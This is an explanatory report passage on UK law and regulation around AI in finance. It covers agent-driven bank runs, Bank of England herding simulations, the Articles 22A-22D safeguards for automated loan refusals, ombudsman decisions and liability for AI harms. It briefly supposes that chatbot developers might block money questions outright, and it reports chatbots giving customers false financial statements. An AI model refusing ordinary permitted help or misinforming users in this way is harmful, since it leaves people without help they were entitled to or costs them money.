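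UK trading venues must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply, but there is no comparable pause for bank deposits. Suppose a rumour about a bank leads 500,000 customers' AI agents to move £20,000 each to safer accounts. Without caps, £10 billion could leave in an afternoon. If each agent could move only £5,000 a day, they would withdraw £2.5 billion on the first day, giving the bank and its regulators more time to respond. Customers could still move the rest themselves, so the cap would slow a run rather than prevent it.

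Every agent in this example does what its customer wants. The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even while working as intended, according to Business Quarter. Mills adds that agents might move savings continuously in normal times, which could change how banks price their accounts. The committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to develop as agents gained more authority. The Bank of England noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

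The Bank is using simulations to learn more. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's tests would focus on herding. In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) use simulated markets to study AI agents that act as portfolio managers. In a speech published by the BIS, Breeden said she wanted to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. If agents herd mainly because they share a model, regulators might want firms to use different ones. If they herd because their stop limits trigger at the same price, it would be easier to vary the limits. The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones, and firms have little reason to share the details of theirs.

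Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to spot patterns across firms that no single firm can see. He calls this approach an Agentic Supervisory Model. Near-miss reports would be useful data for these tools. If one bank blocks and reports a payment to the fake comparison website, the other 19 banks that use the same model may be vulnerable to the same trick, but the report will help them only if the FCA warns them quickly.

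## What customers can demand after an automated decision

Caps, drills and near-miss reports may protect later customers, but they don't help someone a model has already wrongly refused. Suppose the self-employed plumber applies online for his £8,000 loan, and this time no underwriter reviews his application. The model again treats his quiet January as a permanent fall in income and refuses him within seconds. The lender's email gives no reason except that he did not meet its criteria.

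A customer refused a loan by an automated decision can use their data protection rights, complain to the lender and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or go to court. None of these routes entitles them to the loan. Realistically, the most useful result they can get is having a competent person read their bank statements.

### Which decisions count as automated

The main rules are Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with these articles, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. They give people rights over "significant" decisions based "solely on automated processing".

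A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing the plumber almost certainly qualifies, because the introductory text of the UK GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. It is less clear whether offering him the loan at 14% instead of 9% would qualify. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took a broad view in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO wants organisations to apply the safeguards to all their automated decisions unless they can confidently pick out the significant ones.

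The ICO's *What is ADM* explains that automated decision-making need not involve AI, so a lender gains nothing by arguing that its model is only a spreadsheet formula.

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about a person, such as whether they will repay. The ICO's draft requires involvement that is active and not tokenistic. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) points out that people take some part in many decisions usually regarded as automated. For example, someone at the lender chose the 8% cut-off but took no part in the decision about the plumber.

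An underwriter who reads a year of statements and is free to overrule the model is meaningfully involved, while one who clicks "agree" after eight seconds probably isn't. It is harder to classify an underwriter who tries to do the job properly but almost always agrees with the model because of automation bias. The best evidence of her involvement would be how many planted errors she catches, but the plumber is unlikely to see it.

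If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply, and the plumber can't use them to contest the refusal. Lenders therefore have an incentive to add a review step, which can reduce their customers' rights, and to describe a weak review as a strong one. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reported that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when often nobody was meaningfully involved. A lender's "decision support" could easily work the same way.

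EU law closes part of this gap. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. They could use this power to rule out token reviews or to accept them as sufficient.

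### What the lender must offer

If the refusal was solely automated, Article 22C requires the lender to provide four safeguards:

| The plumber must be able to | How he might use it | What the lender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Get information about the decision | He asks why the model refused him and learns that it estimated his income at £1,400 a month | Keep the explanation short, since the Article doesn't set a level of detail |
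| Make representations | He sends two years of accounts in which every January is quiet | Read them and disagree |
| Obtain human intervention | He asks for an underwriter to look at the case | Choose an underwriter who mostly trusts the model |
| Contest the decision | He argues that the income estimate is wrong | Refuse him again |

Article 22C requires "human intervention" but doesn't say it must be meaningful. The same Act uses that word for police and other law enforcement bodies when they reconsider certain automated decisions. A court or the ICO could well read the same requirement into Article 22C, since an intervention designed to change nothing would defeat the purpose, but a lender could use the difference in wording to argue otherwise.

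The plumber also has an older right to ask for a copy of his personal data, usually free and within a month. This can be more useful than asking for an explanation, because if the copy includes the model's income estimate, he can compare it with his tax return.

### Whether the 2025 Act weakened protection

The old Article 22, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, gave people a right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions unless the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now generally make these decisions on any legal ground for using personal data except a new one called recognised legitimate interests. The change isn't retroactive,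 so the old rules still govern a refusal made in January 2026.

A rule close to the old ban on fully automated decisions still applies to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. The plumber's bank statements could show a union subscription and payments to a clinic. If the model used these to infer that he was a union member or was ill, the lender would need his explicit consent or another narrow justification for deciding without a person.

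The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, opposed the reform in Parliament, arguing that it weakened people's protection. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) calls the new regime "more flexible", and the ICO argues that its guidance on the new rules will strengthen protection for individuals. The reform seems to make fairly little practical difference to a loan applicant. Lenders could already automate decisions under the contract exception, and had to offer human intervention and a chance to contest them. The new list of safeguards makes the right to information more explicit. But a lender no longer has to show that automating the decision was necessary, so it falls more to the customer to object afterwards.

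In June 2025 the ICO announced that it would write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which could settle some of these arguments. The regulations requiring the code came into force on 12 May 2026. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* (2026) expected final guidance that summer but did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, with a closing date of 20 November according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). Courts will have to take the final code into account, which could help a customer whose lender relies on a token review.

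If the lender ignores his request, the plumber can use the data protection complaints process that organisations have had to provide since 19 June 2026, then complain to the ICO. The ICO can order a lender to comply, but it can't award him compensation and doesn't investigate every complaint fully. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened legal action. A tribunal can make the ICO deal with a complaint but can't change its answer. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Gyorgy Locsi v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the judge struck out an application because the ICO had already issued an outcome.

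### The Financial Ombudsman Service

The Financial Ombudsman Service is usually a better route for the plumber, because it is free and can order the lender to pay him or reconsider his application. He must first complain to the lender. *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) says Parliament set up the service to resolve individual disputes "quickly and with minimal formality". If he accepts the ombudsman's final decision, it binds the lender, but he generally can't then sue for more over the same complaint.

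The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in the circumstances", considering the law, regulators' rules and guidance, codes of practice and good industry practice at the time. This test is broader than whether the lender broke a rule, and two ombudsmen could reach different answers on similar facts.

In late 2024, the Financial Ombudsman Service decided a complaint against M&S Bank (*DRN-5146289*), whose automated system had refused a woman a credit card. Staff had told the applicant they could do nothing about an automated result. The ombudsman thought a manual review would have been good practice, referring to the Information Commissioner's Office's position on human intervention and to the Consumer Duty. She ordered the bank to carry out a review and pay £100. She refused compensation for interest on the applicant's other cards because there was no clear evidence that the bank's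 conduct had caused this loss.

In 2025 another ombudsman rejected a very similar complaint (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-5672581*). HSBC had told applicants that they had "the right to ask" for a member of staff to review an automated refusal. When one man asked, the bank declined because it considered his case "clear cut". The ombudsman held that the right to ask for a review did not guarantee one, and thought reviews with little chance of success would waste staff time.

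The second decision is hard to reconcile with data protection law, which the ombudsman didn't discuss. Even the old Article 22 gave people a right to human intervention when a lender relied on the contract exception. Article 22C has no exception for clear-cut cases, and the plumber's case would look clear-cut too if the lender considered only the model's score. Both decisions came before the new Articles took effect, and one ombudsman's decision doesn't bind another, so the plumber should cite Article 22C expressly.

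Human review can reverse an automated refusal. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5242765*, from early 2025, Bank of Scotland's automated system refused a man's credit card application, and a manual review then approved it. The bank said it did not know how the system reached decisions and couldn't tell him why it had refused him. The ombudsman awarded £100 on top of the £40 the bank had offered, because the bank had promised applicants a reason. But he could not make the bank reveal commercially sensitive lending criteria. The applicant learned more by asking for a copy of his personal data.

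The closest published case to the plumber's may be the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5829763*, in which M&S Bank's automated process failed to verify an applicant's income. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, partly because the bank had given inconsistent reasons and the income seemed ordinary. A handful of decisions can't show how often such complaints succeed, but they suggest that customers do better when they point to a specific error than when they object to automation in general.

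Compensation is harder to get than a review. If the plumber borrows the £8,000 elsewhere for three years at an annual rate of 24% instead of 9%, he pays about £1,840 more in interest. If the first lender then reviews his case and approves him, he has good evidence, which the M&S applicant lacked, that the original error caused the extra cost. If it refuses him again, he can probably claim only a small sum for inconvenience.

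The test may become less favourable to customers. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that a firm that had complied with the relevant FCA rules should be treated as having acted fairly and reasonably. This would make ombudsman decisions more predictable, but it could make it harder for an ombudsman to rely on good practice, as one did in the M&S decision.

### Going to court

The plumber could sue the lender for breaching data protection law and ask the court for compensation for financial loss and distress, as well as an order making the lender comply. If he suspected that the model disadvantaged people of his ethnic group, he could bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, though he would need evidence about other applicants, which only the lender holds. For claims of up to £10,000 in England and Wales, he could normally use the small claims procedure, where the loser rarely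 pays the winner's legal fees. This limits his risk, but it also means he would probably have to argue about a statistical model without a lawyer.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement isn't binding, but courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier ones. Whittaker (2026), who advised on the statement, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that it concludes existing law can cope. Someone who uses AI carelessly is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A firm can't be vicariously liable for an AI system's conduct as it would be for an employee's, but it can be liable for its own carelessness or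 for an employee's misuse of the system.

This is of limited help to the plumber. The statement excludes data protection, which is probably the basis of his best claim. He had no loan contract with the lender. English negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility for protecting them from it, and a lender assesses applications mainly to protect itself.

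The woman whose bank's chatbot falsely told her that no help was available for customers in arrears would have a stronger claim. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat what a chatbot on a business's website tells customers as the business's own statement. The taskforce would judge negligence by looking at careless choices in design, testing and deployment, not at the false answer alone. Her case might therefore depend on whether the bank had ever tested the chatbot with questions about arrears. She would also have to prove that the answer caused her loss, perhaps by showing that she took out the payday loan the same evening.

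The taskforce sees no special difficulty in proving causation in most AI cases, although it accepts that opaque systems present some of the hardest cases. A court may sometimes ask whether the defendant's conduct materially contributed to the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* predicts that evidence and causation will be central to these disputes, which would make firms' records important. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so these views are mostly informed predictions.

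### Where the chain breaks

Customers can use these routes only if they know there is something to challenge. Organisations have to tell people about solely automated significant decisions, and a lender that refuses credit because of a credit agency's data must name the agency. But a true reason can still be useless to the customer. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5705998*, HSBC refused a man a £20,000 loan and gave credit scoring as the main reason. He got his credit report, and the agency said it had no record of anything that would explain the refusal. The ombudsman held that HSBC had told him enough. The plumber could spend six months improving a credit record that was never the problem, while the model continues to misinterpret his January data.

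A customer who gets a human review may receive the same answer because the reviewer only looked at the model's score, but a careful review can also end in refusal. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5176975*, Tesco Bank's manual review considered an applicant's income information and still refused him, and the ombudsman found the approach fair. The refusal alone may not show the customer how careful the review was, but the customer can ask which documents the reviewer opened and whether they considered evidence from earlier years. An ombudsman can ask the lender for the file, so a good record of the review helps an honest lender as well as the customer.

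The system works worst when the harm to each customer is small. Suppose the January error adds an average of £35 in interest to the loans of 20,000 self-employed borrowers instead of causing refusals. The lender collects an extra £700,000, but few borrowers would take the time to complain about £35, even if they knew about it. A group claim is difficult too. In *Lloyd v Google* in 2021, the Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because the claim sought a standard payment for each person without proof of individual damage. That case concerned an older Act, but the same problem is likely to arise under the current law.

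An ombudsman can't fill this gap. The man whose loan application HSBC refused wanted the ombudsman to consider how automated systems were affecting consumers in general, but the ombudsman replied that only the FCA could do that. The FCA can make a lender find and compensate all 20,000 borrowers without waiting for them to complain, but it has to learn about the error first. An individual can't easily make the FCA act. The Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews complaints about the financial regulators, described a man who blamed a refusal on banks' "bots", lost at the ombudsman and then complained about the FCA. In another case, the Complaints Commissioner (2026) rejected a complaint that the FCA was failing to make the ombudsman apply the FCA's own Principles.

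### Bad advice from an unregulated chatbot

After he is turned down, the plumber asks a general-purpose chatbot how to free up some cash. He owes £4,000 on a credit card with ten months left at 0% interest. According to the chatbot's reply, he can skip two payments without losing the offer. He skips them, the card company ends the offer and charges him 24%, and the mistake costs him around £700.

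If the card company's own chatbot had told him this, he could complain to the company and then to the ombudsman, who could order a refund. With a general-purpose chatbot, he probably can't do either. The Personal Finance Society's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services* notes that such advice comes without access to the ombudsman, because no FCA-authorised firm is responsible for it. Articles 22A to 22D don't help him either, because the chatbot gave him information but made no decision about him.

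The plumber could sue the chatbot's provider, but the law would help him less than it would against a bank. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. Questions about credit cards are foreseeable, so the plumber could argue that the provider should be liable. He would still have to show that the provider owed him a duty of care, and its terms probably warn users to check important answers. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that marketing could matter, because a company that sells an "intelligent assistant" has arguably promised something like the service of a human secretary. Suing would make little sense for him if it cost more than £700.

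By one reported figure, only 40% of consumers know they would have no recourse in such a case. Mills's consumer research found that one in five UK adults were open to letting AI make decisions for them. Demand was strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments, where bad advice can cost far more than £700.

Mills's first priority recommendation is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between what the FCA regulates and what it doesn't. The boundary currently depends on the activity, so a general-purpose tool can influence many financial decisions without clear oversight. The argument for moving it is that the plumber suffers the same loss whichever chatbot misleads him. The main risk is that developers would block questions about money. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, so many of the others might lose help that is usually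 right and have nothing to replace it.

A narrower change could cover chatbots only when they recommend a particular product to a particular person or act on that person's accounts. This would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't clearly cover the case of the plumber, who received a false statement about how credit cards work. The Personal Finance Society would have the FCA start by acting against promotions that present AI-generated guidance as advice. The FCA's board can decide whether to pursue Mills's recommendation, but the Treasury would generally have to change the law to alter which activities need authorisation.
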